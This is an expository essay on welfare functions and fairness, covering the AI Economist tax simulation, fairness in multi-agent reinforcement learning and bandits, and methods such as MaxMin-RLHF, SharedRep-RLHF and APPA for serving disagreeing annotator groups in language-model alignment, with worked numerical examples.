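Daniel Hausman thinks the whole debate starts from the wrong question. In an earlier paper, *Is Equality (or Priority) Intrinsically Valuable?* (Hausman, 2014), he treated egalitarianism and prioritarianism as claims about how to distribute improvements in well-being. In his symposium paper, *Equality versus Priority* (Hausman, 2015), he calls the choice between them "mislabelled and misconceived". He argues that we need to explain why inequalities matter for more than their effects on unrelated goals such as total well-being. His answer is that reducing them serves a commitment to people's equal moral status. That commitment does not favour one formula everywhere, so a person who holds it may look like a prioritarian, an egalitarian of another kind, or neither, depending on the circumstances and on what there is to distribute.

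## A tax planner rewarded for productivity times equality

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at the software company Salesforce published two papers on the AI Economist, a program that learns to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Its main objective multiplies total income by a measure of equality derived from the Gini coefficient. When this product is written out as a sum, the richest person's income has zero weight, even though the formula looks like an even compromise between output and equality.

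### A small economy with a government

Zheng, Trott and colleagues built the first version, with four simulated workers (agents), in *The AI Economist* (2020). Their 2021 follow-up, which has the same main title, adds worlds with ten agents.

The agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, sell them to each other for coins, and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on that agent's skill. Every action costs labour, from 0.05 units for a trade to 2.1 for a house. An agent's utility rises with its coins, C, and falls with its accumulated labour, L:

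uᵢ = (Cᵢ^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − Lᵢ, with η = 0.23

The exponent makes each extra coin worth slightly less than the one before. Agents with low building skill learn on their own to gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled learn to buy materials and build. Without taxes, the agents' incomes end up very unequal.

A separate program, the planner, acts as the government. A run lasts 1,000 steps and contains ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner picks a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. At the end of the year the simulation collects the taxes and divides the revenue equally among the agents. The planner can observe coins, materials and market prices, but not the agents' skill. Higher taxes make incomes more equal, but they make work less rewarding, so agents produce less.

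### Why the training is unstable

Reinforcement learning trains both the agents and the planner. At each step, an agent's reward is the change in its own utility, and the planner's reward is the change in social welfare. The aim is to find the tax rates that give the highest welfare once every agent has responded to them in its own interest.

This is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because each side keeps changing the other's problem. If the planner raises a tax rate, some work may no longer be worth doing, and the agents have to learn again. As they change their behaviour, the same tax schedule produces a different level of welfare, so what the planner learned may no longer hold. Both sides also try random actions to learn, which makes it harder to tell what caused a good or bad result.

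Early in training, the agents can easily learn to do nothing, because many actions require labour and few of them earn coins. A planner that is still exploring makes this worse when it happens to set very high taxes, because even good choices then earn almost nothing.

Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by introducing the difficulties one at a time. The agents first trained without taxes while the cost of labour rose gradually. The researchers then added taxes, with a maximum rate that rose from 10% to 100%. Early in this phase, they also kept the planner's choices close to random, so that the agents learned to respond to many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise. This phase lasted a billion steps.

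The researchers first tested the method in a much simpler economy, where each agent makes a single decision about how much to work. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax rates in such an economy. It uses the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, which measures how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. With 100 agents, the planner learned a schedule very close to Saez's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. No such formula exists for the economy with trade and ten tax years, so there the researchers could only compare the planner with other taxes.

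### Two definitions of welfare

The product objective has two factors. With N agents and a Gini coefficient of G, they are

equality = 1 − (N/(N − 1)) × G
productivity = Σᵢ Cᵢ

and welfare is one times the other. The largest Gini coefficient that N people can have is (N − 1)/N, when one of them owns everything, so the fraction N/(N − 1) stretches the equality score to run from 0 to 1.

Productivity and equality are both calculated from the coins that agents hold after taxes and redistribution. All the revenue goes back to the agents, so the total is the same before and after tax. Neither factor includes labour, so the product ranks two tax schedules equally if they lead to the same holdings, even if the agents work twice as hard under one of them.

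The other objective does count labour, because it adds up utilities:

welfare = Σᵢ ωᵢ uᵢ, with ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ and all the weights adding up to 1

The 2021 paper calls this objective utilitarian, although the 2020 paper uses that word only for a sum with equal weights. The 2021 paper is also slightly inconsistent about what "income" means. Its main text bases the weights on income before tax, while its methods section uses the coins an agent holds, as in the formula above.

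### The hidden weights

Like the plain product of total and equality, this one can be rewritten as the total minus a multiple of the gaps between people:

equality × productivity = Σᵢ Cᵢ − (1/(N − 1)) × (sum of the gaps between all pairs)

This has the same weight on the gaps as Enflo's standard egalitarian formula, and it is the heaviest weight at which nobody's gain can lower the score. Sorting the agents from poorest to richest turns the expression into a rank-weighted sum, in which the coins of the k-th poorest agent have a weight of 2(N − k)/(N − 1). For four agents, the scaling of the Gini coefficient makes the weights steeper than they would otherwise be:

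| Agent | Weight in the AI Economist's product | Weight in total × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 2 | 1.75 |
| Second poorest | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Second richest | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Richest | 0 | 0.25 |

With two agents the weights are 2 and 0, so the product is twice the lower income. The pair (1, 9) has a total of 10 and an equality score of 0.2, so its product is 2. The pair (1, 1) has a total of 2 and perfect equality, so its product is also 2. The objective is therefore identical to the worst-off objective, although it appears to balance output and equality. The scaling matters less in larger groups. With 100 people the weights run from 2 to 0, compared with 1.99 to 0.01 for the total times one minus the ordinary Gini coefficient. Zheng and colleagues worked with four and ten agents, where the difference is larger.

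The richest agent has a weight of zero, so it matters to this planner only as a taxpayer and as a customer for other agents' wood and stone. The four weights add up to 4, so a coin of tax revenue, split equally, adds 1 to welfare. If the richest agent earns one more coin in a bracket with a tax rate of 60%, revenue and welfare both grow by 0.6, while the part that the agent keeps adds nothing. At a tax rate of zero, the whole coin would add nothing.

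The inverse-income objective behaves differently. If utility equalled coins, the weighted average would be the harmonic mean, the power family's average at α = 2. With the researchers' utility function, however, welfare can fall when an agent gains coins. Suppose that neither of two agents has done any work and the poorer one has 1 coin, which gives it a utility of 0. Welfare is about 0.58 if the richer agent has 9 coins, but about 0.43 if it has 100. The richer agent's utility rises from 5.8 to 43.7, but its weight drops from 1/10 to 1/101.

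### What the planner achieved

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues compared the AI Economist, a planner trained to maximise productivity times equality, with a free market without taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and the Saez tax. Relative to the free market, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, which increased the product of the two by about 31%. Its product was 16% higher than that of the Saez tax, the next best system. The planner also had the highest equality of all four systems and the smallest loss of output of the three with taxes.

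In 2021, the planner beat the Saez tax in the main four-agent world by a little over 12% on the product and a little over 8% on the inverse-income objective. With ten agents in the same layout, its leads were 8.6% and 2%. The 2021 comparison is more demanding because the researchers searched for the elasticity that gave Saez's formula its best results, whereas in 2020 they estimated it by regression. In the four-agent world, the best elasticity was about 3, while the regression estimate was about 0.87. Comparing the two taxes on the product still somewhat favours the planner, because Saez's formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities rather than the product.

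The choice of objective also changed the ranking of the existing taxes. The Saez tax always scored higher than the US tax on the inverse-income objective, but the US tax often scored higher on productivity times equality, especially with ten agents. A government choosing between them could therefore determine the result by its choice of objective, before looking at any evidence about taxpayers.

The simulation suggests why Saez's formula falls short here. The formula assumes that a change in one person's behaviour does not affect anyone else's income. In the four-agent world, a higher tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins applied directly only to the most skilled agent, but it led that agent to buy less wood and stone. The price of materials fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled agents. This matters a great deal under the product objective, because money the top earner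 spends on materials goes from an agent whose income has zero weight to agents whose income has positive weight.

Agents also learned to avoid tax. Under schedules with lower rates on high incomes, they alternated between years of high and low income, which moved more of their income into the low-rate brackets. The planner kept its lead despite this.

The planner's tax schedules were unlike those it was compared with. In the four-agent world of 2021, it set the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets on either side. With ten agents, overall rates were lower when the planner maximised the product than when it maximised the inverse-income objective. Zheng and colleagues write that the environments are too complex to explain the schedules intuitively. That would be a serious drawback in a real tax system, where a government has to explain to people why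 they pay what they do.

### From simulated workers to people

In 2020 the researchers tested a learned tax schedule on people. US workers recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk played a five-minute version of the game in groups of four and earned real money in proportion to their utility. The researchers removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was easy enough to use, and divided the bracket limits by three because people produced less than the agents. Some players blocked others from reaching materials, which the agents had not learned to do.

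The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez and US taxes on the product, and significantly better than the free market. It did significantly better than all three on the inverse-income measure, although it had been trained to maximise the product. The samples were small, with 58 people in the batch that tested the product and 51 in the other. The researchers also excluded 14 of the 125 games because total income was below 1,000 coins, which they attribute to lost connections, inactive players and similar problems. But productivity is one of the two factors in the product, so the filter could also have removed games in which a tax discouraged people from working.

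Zheng and colleagues say they do not endorse the schedule for a real economy, and they repeated in 2021 that the results are not ready for use as policy. Their simulation has only a few agents, which are perfectly self-interested and differ mainly in how much they earn from a house. The researchers also warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality, then avoid responsibility by saying that an AI system produced the result. A choice of values can easily go unnoticed even when nobody intends to hide it, since few people who read "equality times productivity" would guess that this objective gives the top income a weight of zero.

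### The price of fairness

The loss of output under a fairer policy is known as the price of fairness. As a share, it is

price of fairness = (best total − total under the fairer choice) / best total

Choosing (4, 4) over (1, 9) gives up 2 of 10 units, or 20% of the total. If the free market's output is the highest possible total in the 2020 simulation, the AI Economist's taxes lost 11% of it. The Saez and US taxes lost more and achieved less equality, so the loss depends on how good the policy is as well as on how much equality it brings.

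*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives an example in which four agents compete for one job over 100 steps. Whoever holds the job earns 1 unit per step, but nobody earns anything in a step when the job changes hands. If one agent keeps the job throughout, the total is 100. If the agents simply take turns, they share 50 equally, which is a loss of 50%. With four long turns they earn 24 each, for a total of 96 and a loss of only 4%. The last two plans are equally fair, and their totals differ only because of how often the job changes hands.

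Kumar and Yeoh look for such plans by maximising (1 − β) × total + β × fairness, where both terms use the same list of accumulated payoffs. The fairness term can be minus the variance, a sum from the power family or a rank-weighted sum. Ordinary training already estimates how much each action will eventually earn an agent. For each action, their method calculates how much the fairness term would change if the agent received that amount, and adds this change to the action's value. A central program then allocates the resources. Because the adjustment happens after training, a designer can change β without retraining the agents.

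This isn't enough in the job example, because any agent's gain raises a power-family or rank-weighted sum. The holder therefore always calculates that it should keep the job, even when β is 1 and only fairness counts. To fix this, Kumar and Yeoh add a correction that compares the fairness gain from giving the resource to one agent with the average fairness gain from giving it to another. A moderate correction led to plans close to the best one. When both the correction and β were high, the rank-weighted version fell back to simple turn-taking, so more weight on fairness reduced the total without making the split more equal.

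They also applied the method to records of households that had received help with homelessness. The total to minimise is the households' combined probability of becoming homeless again, and the spread is the Gini coefficient of the average probability in different demographic groups. They express the effect on the total as a ratio, so 1.05 means 5% more returns to homelessness. In 38 experiments, each grouping the households by a different characteristic, the method could improve the Gini coefficient by 60% for 90% of the characteristics. A Gini coefficient of failures needs care, because the same outcomes give a different coefficient when counted as successes. If two groups have failure rates of 10% and 20%, the coefficient is 0.17, but for their success rates of 90% and 80% it is only 0.03.

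### When fairness seems to cost nothing

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found cases where fairer training did not reduce output. In their method, all agents maximise one shared score, calculated by applying the power family's function to each agent's expected return and adding the results. During training, this is equivalent to dividing each agent's possible improvement by (ν + V)^α, where V is its expected return and ν is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. When ν is negligible, α sets the same exchange rate between better-off and worse-off agents as in any sum from the power family.

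The researchers tested the method in two games that reward short-sighted behaviour. In Common Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back only if enough of them remain. In CleanUp, apples grow only while a river is clean enough, so an agent has to stop picking to clean it. In Common Harvest, agents with the fair objective seemed to collect slightly more apples than agents that used the same algorithms to maximise the total, and the Gini coefficient was lower. In CleanUp, the advantage in apples was minimal, though higher values of α again tended to make the outcome more equal. An earlier algorithm that maximises the sum of logarithms matched one of the two new algorithms in Common Harvest and appeared to do better than both in CleanUp.

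Strictly speaking, the price of fairness cannot be negative, because no policy can exceed the best total. If agents trained for fairness collect more apples than agents trained to maximise apples, the apple-maximising agents have not found the best policy. The fair objective may have helped agents find a better policy by keeping the weaker ones involved, but the evidence for any gain in output is thin. Xu and colleagues describe the difference as slight, and the bands around their curves show variation within a stretch of training, not between repeated runs.

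They also prove that an idealised version of the method never lowers the shared score from one update to the next and approaches policies that no single agent can improve on by changing only its own behaviour. Such a policy may still be far from the best joint one. In practice, training deteriorated when α was above 1. The better-off agents then had almost no weight, so progress depended on the worst performers, and the training signal became erratic if they failed to explore.

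### The cost of learning fairly

A strong aversion to inequality can also slow learning. In *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026) study a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among k options with unknown average payoffs. The options might be treatments, with a new patient in each of T rounds. The usual measure of failure, regret, is the gap between the best treatment's average benefit and the average benefit the patients could expect. Under this measure, good results for later patients can offset poor care for early ones.

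Sarkar and colleagues replace that plain average with a power mean over the patients, in which low values count for more. Its strictness is set by q, which corresponds to α − 1 in the power family. For q up to 1, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee is proportional to √(k/T), apart from logarithmic factors, as for the plain average. For q above 1, it is proportional to √(k^q/T), again apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret with ten treatments and q = 2 is therefore about three times as large as for the plain average, and the learner needs about ten times as many patients to bring it down to the same level.

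The proof uses a case in which one treatment works and the others have an average benefit of zero. At the start, the learner has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right one, so an early patient's expected benefit is only 1/k of what it could be. The power mean raises this fraction to the power −q, which gives a penalty proportional to k^q. No algorithm can remove this penalty, but earlier ones added to it by trying all treatments equally often at first, which gave a regret proportional to √(k^(q+1)/T). The new algorithm puts the treatments in random order and tries those near the front more often. Once it finds one that is very likely to have some benefit, it pairs every further risky trial with a use of that treatment.

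This loss is different in kind from the 11% loss in the tax simulation. Regret under the power mean and regret under the plain average measure different things, so the result does not imply that strict fairness reduces the patients' total benefit by a factor of three. The result also concerns the benefit each patient can expect before chance decides which treatment they get, so two patients with the same expected benefit may still receive very different care.

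## One language model for groups that disagree

In the tax simulation, the planner could take coins from one agent and give them to another, but a developer who trains a language model has nothing comparable to redistribute. If some users want short answers and others want long ones, and the model can't tell who is asking, every answer suits one side better than the other. In standard RLHF, which side the answers suit better depends largely on how many annotators each side has.

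### How a pooled reward model loses a minority

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which links the rewards r₁ and r₂ of two answers to the chance that a person prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If annotators pick one answer over another 90% of the time, training sets its reward about 2.2 higher, because the odds are 9 to 1 and exp(2.2) is roughly 9. Suppose one group has ten times as many annotators as another. The larger group picks answer X over answer Y 90% of the time, and the smaller group does so only 10% of the time. In the pooled data X wins about 83% of comparisons, which puts its reward about 1.6 above Y's. The smaller group's choices narrow the gap, but a language model trained to maximise this reward will still favour X for everybody.

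*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the annotations. The model therefore combines the groups' choices rather than their benefits. The paper also proves a lower bound on what a group loses compared with having a model of its own. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share and ε measures how far its choices differ from those of other groups. As a group's share falls from a half to one in eleven, 1 − η rises from 0.5 to 0.91.

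Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. The result is weaker than that name suggests, because any single model, including one trained by their own method, falls short of a tailored one when groups want different things. Their measurements are more informative than the label, and come from training one reward model on two simulated groups in different proportions. With equal numbers, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first was 72%.

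How much a minority loses also depends on how the language model uses what it has learned. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that is trained to fit pooled choices and then gives each answer with the probability it has learned. If training and use involve the same questions, the effect on everyone's welfare is exactly the same as if the model picked a random annotator for each question and gave that person's answer. In the example above, the model would give answer Y 17% of the time. Training that pushes towards the highest reward can reduce that share further. Even proportional treatment can do a lot of harm, because a few people who care intensely about an issue will usually lose to a large majority that barely cares.

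### Statements for a divided group

Two years before MaxMin-RLHF, DeepMind researchers put explicit welfare functions into a language system. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited people in the UK, in groups of four or five, to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on that person's written opinion. The system used the power family, at a chosen level of inequality aversion, to combine the predictions for each candidate into a score, and kept the highest-scoring statement.

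The main tests used the plain average. Participants preferred the resulting statements to those from the same language model with prompting alone more than 70% of the time. They also preferred the best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time. On questions that had split the group, every member agreed at least somewhat with at least one statement in 41% of rounds. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the process, those members agreed less with the statements, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The statements therefore depended on the particular group's views and were not just bland enough to suit anyone.

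Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues selected statements for the highest mean, the highest product and the highest minimum, and none of the three methods clearly beat the others on its own measure. The one clear difference was the opposite of what was intended, as statements chosen for the mean had a higher minimum than statements chosen for the minimum. The researchers suspect that maximising the mean already helped the strongest dissenters. The 16 candidate statements may also have been too similar for the selection method to matter much, since they all came from one model. A minimum also depends on one person's predicted score, so a prediction error can distort it more than it would an average of four or five scores.

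All of this assumes that one person's predicted agreement is comparable with another's. Bakker and colleagues say that they make this assumption for simplicity.

### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues applied the worst-off objective to a single model meant for everybody, whereas a consensus statement only has to suit the few people who will read it. Their method first groups annotators by their choices. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each annotator to the model that best fits that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats. To train the language model, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward at each step and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

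Suppose two groups' rewards are measured on the same scale, and the developer can choose between policy A, with rewards of (0.9, 0.3), and policy B, with rewards of (0.6, 0.55). A developer maximising the plain average would choose A, because its rewards total 1.2, compared with 1.15 for B. Under the worst-off objective, the developer would choose B, because its lowest reward is 0.55, compared with 0.3 for A. Moving from A to B lowers the first group's reward by 0.3 and raises the second group's by 0.25.

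The worst-off objective does not depend on the size of the groups. If group two contains one person in every hundred, then under policy B 99 people each lose 0.3 so that one person can gain 0.25. Some developers will want to protect a small minority this way, but averaging over groups, averaging over people, and looking only at the worst-off group are three different choices.

*MaxMin-RLHF* first tests the method on film reviews, using the small language model GPT-2. Four fifths of the simulated annotators wanted positive text and one fifth wanted short text. GPT-2 learned to write positive but long reviews when trained with a single reward model, and reviews that were both positive and short when trained with the worst-off objective. The two preferences are compatible, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases like A and B, where one group's gain is the other's loss.

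In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 annotators in two groups with different tastes. They then trained Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the untrained model. On one pair of groups, the MaxMin model won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A model trained with a single reward, on data with ten annotators from the first group for each one from the second, won 55% and 45%.

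That comparison favours the new method, because its training data seem to have been split equally between the two groups. A single reward model trained on equally split data won 56% and 52%, which reduces the new method's advantage for the second group from fifteen points to eight. On the other two pairs of groups, the advantage was two or three points. With only 50 test questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

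*MPO* (2025), a paper on combining models trained for different preferences, points out that the worst-off objective is a weighted sum of the rewards, with the weights chosen to make the sum as low as possible. For policies A and B, those weights are 0 for group one and 1 for group two. A group can therefore go from having no influence on training to having all of it as soon as its reward becomes the lowest.

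### When the worst-served group is small

MaxMin-RLHF needs a separate reward model for each group, and a small group provides few annotations to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served smaller minorities worse, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority reached about 20%. The method still aimed to raise the lowest reward, but its estimate of that reward was poor.

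Their alternative is a reward model with a shared layer that picks out a few traits, such as conciseness or correctness, and a separate set of weights on those traits for each group. All annotators help to train the shared layer, so the minority's data are needed only to estimate how much it values each trait. In the error bounds that Mukherjee and colleagues use, the uncertainty about a group's rewards shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. For MaxMin-RLHF, that number includes only the group's own comparisons, whereas for the shared version it includes everybody's. If the minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the shared version's bound is about ten times tighter, other things being equal.

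They tested both methods on two tasks in which the groups shared one preference. For film reviews, both groups wanted short text, but the minority also wanted it to be mostly positive. For school mathematics problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority cared mainly about brevity and the minority about detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score.

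| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model trained for the worst-off group with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so neither method came close to what is possible when the rewards are known. The shared layer helped at every minority size on reviews, but on mathematics it helped only up to 10%, and MaxMin-RLHF scored higher at 15% and 20%. The mathematics results are also erratic. MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, and the shared version did worse as the minority grew, although more data about a group should not make a model serve it worse.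 Differences between training runs may explain part of this.

These experiments assume that the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, which is often the hardest thing to establish in practice. The clustering in *MaxMin-RLHF* assigned every simulated user correctly after four rounds, but the researchers had set the number of groups to two, and GPT-4 had simulated each user by following one of two instructions. Real annotators may agree about politics but disagree about how long a response should be. The developer then has to choose how many groups to use, and that choice affects who counts as worst off.

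### Zero points and noisy groups

The worst-off objective compares reward levels between groups, but the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards within a group. Adding 5 to all of the worst-off group's rewards can make it the best-off group without changing any of its predicted choices.

Suppose group one picks X over Y 90% of the time, and group two picks Y over X 60% of the time. The reward gaps are about 2.2 and 0.4. A developer wants to mix the two answers so that the lower of the groups' average rewards is as high as possible. The right mix depends on where the developer sets zero for each group:

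| Answer with a reward of zero | Share of X in the best mix |
|---|---|
| The one the group likes less | 16% |
| Neither: zero lies halfway between the two | 50% |
| The one the group likes more | 84% |

All three versions fit the annotations equally well. The developer can't determine from the data which is right, because annotators say only which of two answers they prefer, not how well off each would make them.

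The first row also shows how a noisy group can dominate. Group two's gap of 0.4 may mean that its members hardly care, disagree among themselves, or clicked carelessly. If the less-liked answer scores zero, their rewards can never exceed 0.4, so they are usually the worst off and get their preferred answer 84% of the time. With a plain sum, the same small gap would give them less influence than group one. The sum favours groups whose choices are consistent, whether or not they have more at stake.

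A theorem in *SharedRep-RLHF* supports a similar conclusion. For each group, Mukherjee and colleagues consider the distribution of answers that would suit it best without straying too far from the original model. They identify the worst-off group as the one whose distribution has the highest entropy, or is most spread out. That tends to be a group with weak or inconsistent preferences. But the result can't hold for every choice of zero point on the groups' reward scales, because subtracting 100 from all of one group's rewards makes it the worst off without changing its entropy.

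Mukherjee and colleagues use the theorem to estimate how much data is enough to identify the worst-off group. In their bound, halving the smallest entropy gap between that group and any other multiplies that amount by 16. Confusing two groups with nearly equal rewards may do little harm, but bad annotations can cause an error that directs all of training towards the wrong group.

### Weights that change during training

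Some rules fall between the plain average and the worst-off objective, giving every group some weight. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed one that is the Kolm–Pollak formula under another name, with a single parameter that the developer fixes before training. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) replaces that parameter with weights that change during training.

Their method keeps a running average, h, of each group's reward, with recent results counting for more. Each group's weight is proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1). If two groups have running averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. At 0.9 and 0.3, as under policy A, the second group would have more than 99% of the weight, so a large gap makes the method almost identical to the worst-off objective.

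The weights then enter this formula, for N groups with rewards r and weights a:

combined reward = ln((1/N) Σ exp(a × r))

Unlike the Kolm–Pollak formula, this one has positive exponents, so by itself it slightly favours uneven rewards. With equal weights of ½, rewards of (0.9, 0.3) score 0.311 and rewards of (0.6, 0.6) score 0.300. Any preference for equality must therefore come from the changing weights.

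*APPA* also switches to a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal. For each question, the method calculates the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean, and converts it into a fairness index of 1/(1 + CV²). If the average index over a batch of questions reaches 0.99, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean, training uses the plain average until the index falls below 0.99.

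In the running example, the index is 0.8 for policy A and 0.998 for policy B. The weights move the model from A towards B, but at B the switch turns them off, and the plain average moves the model back towards A. If the model can blend the two policies on every question, it should settle at about 12% A and 88% B, where the rewards are roughly 0.64 and 0.52 and the index is 0.99. The switch therefore works much like a limit on the spread of the same rewards that the method adds up.

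Srewa and colleagues tested three small language models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on multiple-choice opinion surveys. In GlobalQA the groups are countries, and in OQA they are sections of the US population. For each question, the model predicted how people would divide among the answers, or ranked the answers by popularity. Each group gave a high reward if the prediction was close to its own answers. The training was federated, meaning that the groups kept their survey data private and sent back only the rewards.

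On GlobalQA, the adaptive method gave the highest average score and the highest worst-group score for all three models. With Gemma-2-2B, the average across countries was 0.861 and the lowest country score was 0.843. Across all the tests, the method's largest worst-group improvement over training on the plain average was 28%. Training only on the lowest reward gave lower worst-group scores on GlobalQA than the adaptive method. Since that training was meant to raise the lowest reward, the problem was probably in the training process rather than the goal.

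The results on OQA were less uniform. When the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, predicted answer shares, training on the lowest reward gave an average of 0.823, compared with 0.780 for the adaptive method. Srewa and colleagues attributed this to the model's size. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the answers, the adaptive method gave a much better average (0.499 compared with 0.434) but a slightly lower worst-group score (0.285 compared with 0.294). The fairness index for the ranking tasks ended between 0.70 and 0.89, far below the threshold, so the return to a plain average mattered mainly when the models predicted answer shares.

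The rewards all run from 0 to 1, but equal scores may not matter equally to the people concerned. A score of 0.8 means the same distance from Nigerian answers as from German answers, yet that distance may matter more to one group than to the other. Many countries had not answered every question, so a second model produced the "survey answers" used for scoring. If those answers are inaccurate for a country, the language model can earn a high score without representing that country's people well. In OQA, the groups overlap because the same person can be male, Protestant, Republican and from the South, so protecting the lowest-scoring group is not the same as protecting the people who are worst served.

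### Floors as extra weight

A developer may want to guarantee the worst-off group a decent minimum rather than help it as much as possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to write such guarantees so that a computer can find the best model that meets them.

They describe every answer by a list of features and assume that a person's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of those features. Suppose answer X is 2 units longer and 1 unit warmer in tone than answer Y. A model that picks X with probability 0.8 is 0.3 more likely to pick it than a coin flip would be. Its impact, measured relative to the coin flip, is 0.3 × (2, 1) = (0.6, 0.3), or 0.6 more length and 0.3 more warmth. Someone who values length at −1 and warmth at 3 gains −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3. Someone who values length at −2 and warmth at 1 gets −1.2 + 0.3 = −0.9, so they would have been better off with the coin flip.

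Averaging over all questions gives the model's impact vector, ψ. If θₙ lists the values of person n, that person's welfare is

Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

where the dot means multiplying the entries pair by pair and adding the results. Welfare depends on a model's internal parameters in a complicated way, but on ψ it is linear. A demand that person n receive at least b then becomes the linear constraint θₙ · ψ ≥ b. The set of possible impacts is also convex, because the model can choose any probability for each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can produce any blend of policies in the interior of the set, so nobody has to toss a coin between two models. Blends on the boundary are available only as limits.

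Suppose the developer sets a floor of 0.4 for group two and can mix policies A and B. With a share x of A, group two receives 0.55 − 0.25x, which meets the floor when x is at most 0.6. The total, 1.15 + 0.05x, increases with x, so the best choice is the largest share of A the floor allows, which gives a mix of 60% A and 40% B.

| Objective | Choice | Group one | Group two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
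| Plain average | A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Floor of 0.4 for group two | 60% A, 40% B | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.18 |
| Sum of logarithms | 10% A, 90% B | 0.63 | 0.525 | 1.155 |
| Worst-off | B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 |

The floor has the same effect as extra weight on group two. If group two counts 1.2 times as much as group one, A scores 0.9 + 1.2 × 0.3 = 1.26 and B scores 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.55 = 1.26. Every mixture of the two also scores 1.26, including the one that the floor selects. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, the best model under a set of floors also maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, in which person n has the original weight wₙ plus an extra weight ηₙ. This extra weight is the multiplier on person n's floor, and it is zero if that floor isn't binding.

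The extra weight of 0.2 on group two is the rate at which the total falls as the floor rises, so raising the floor from 0.40 to 0.41 lowers the total by 0.002. We can't tell from the weight how much protection group two has, because any floor between 0.3 and 0.55 gives the same total weight of 1.2, the ratio of group one's loss to group two's gain (0.3/0.25). A developer who used the weight without the floor would find A and B tied at 1.2, but would pick A at 1.19 and B at 1.21. Maximising a concave sum can select the 60% mixture without a tie, at an α of about 0.27 in the power family, though that value would change with the policies on offer.

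The worst-off objective is a special case. If everyone's floor is the highest minimum that any model can achieve, which is 0.55 here, only models that are best for the worst off remain, and the developer picks the one with the highest total. A floor of zero avoids the problem of scale, because it requires that nobody be worse off than with a coin flip, and multiplying a person's rewards by ten doesn't change that. A rule that nobody may lose more than, say, 10% of the most they could have gained avoids it too. The total still depends on scale, because in the Bradley–Terry formula people who choose more consistently have larger values.

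Limits on harm can also depend on what others gain. In a version that Wojtowicz and colleagues call public spirit, a person must accept a loss if the average gain is large enough. When the parameter is ½, the loss may be as large as the average gain, and when it is zero, no loss is allowed. Another version limits how much everybody else may lose to accommodate one person. It gives less relative weight to people whose accommodation would cause others large losses, whereas a floor gives extra weight to people who would otherwise suffer.

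Wojtowicz and colleagues computed these policies for real choices about kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators. The highest-total policy, pooled RLHF and the rule that follows a random annotator each left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would have. Floors removed those losses, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of that fall came from a small number of annotators whose floors were binding, and removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off.

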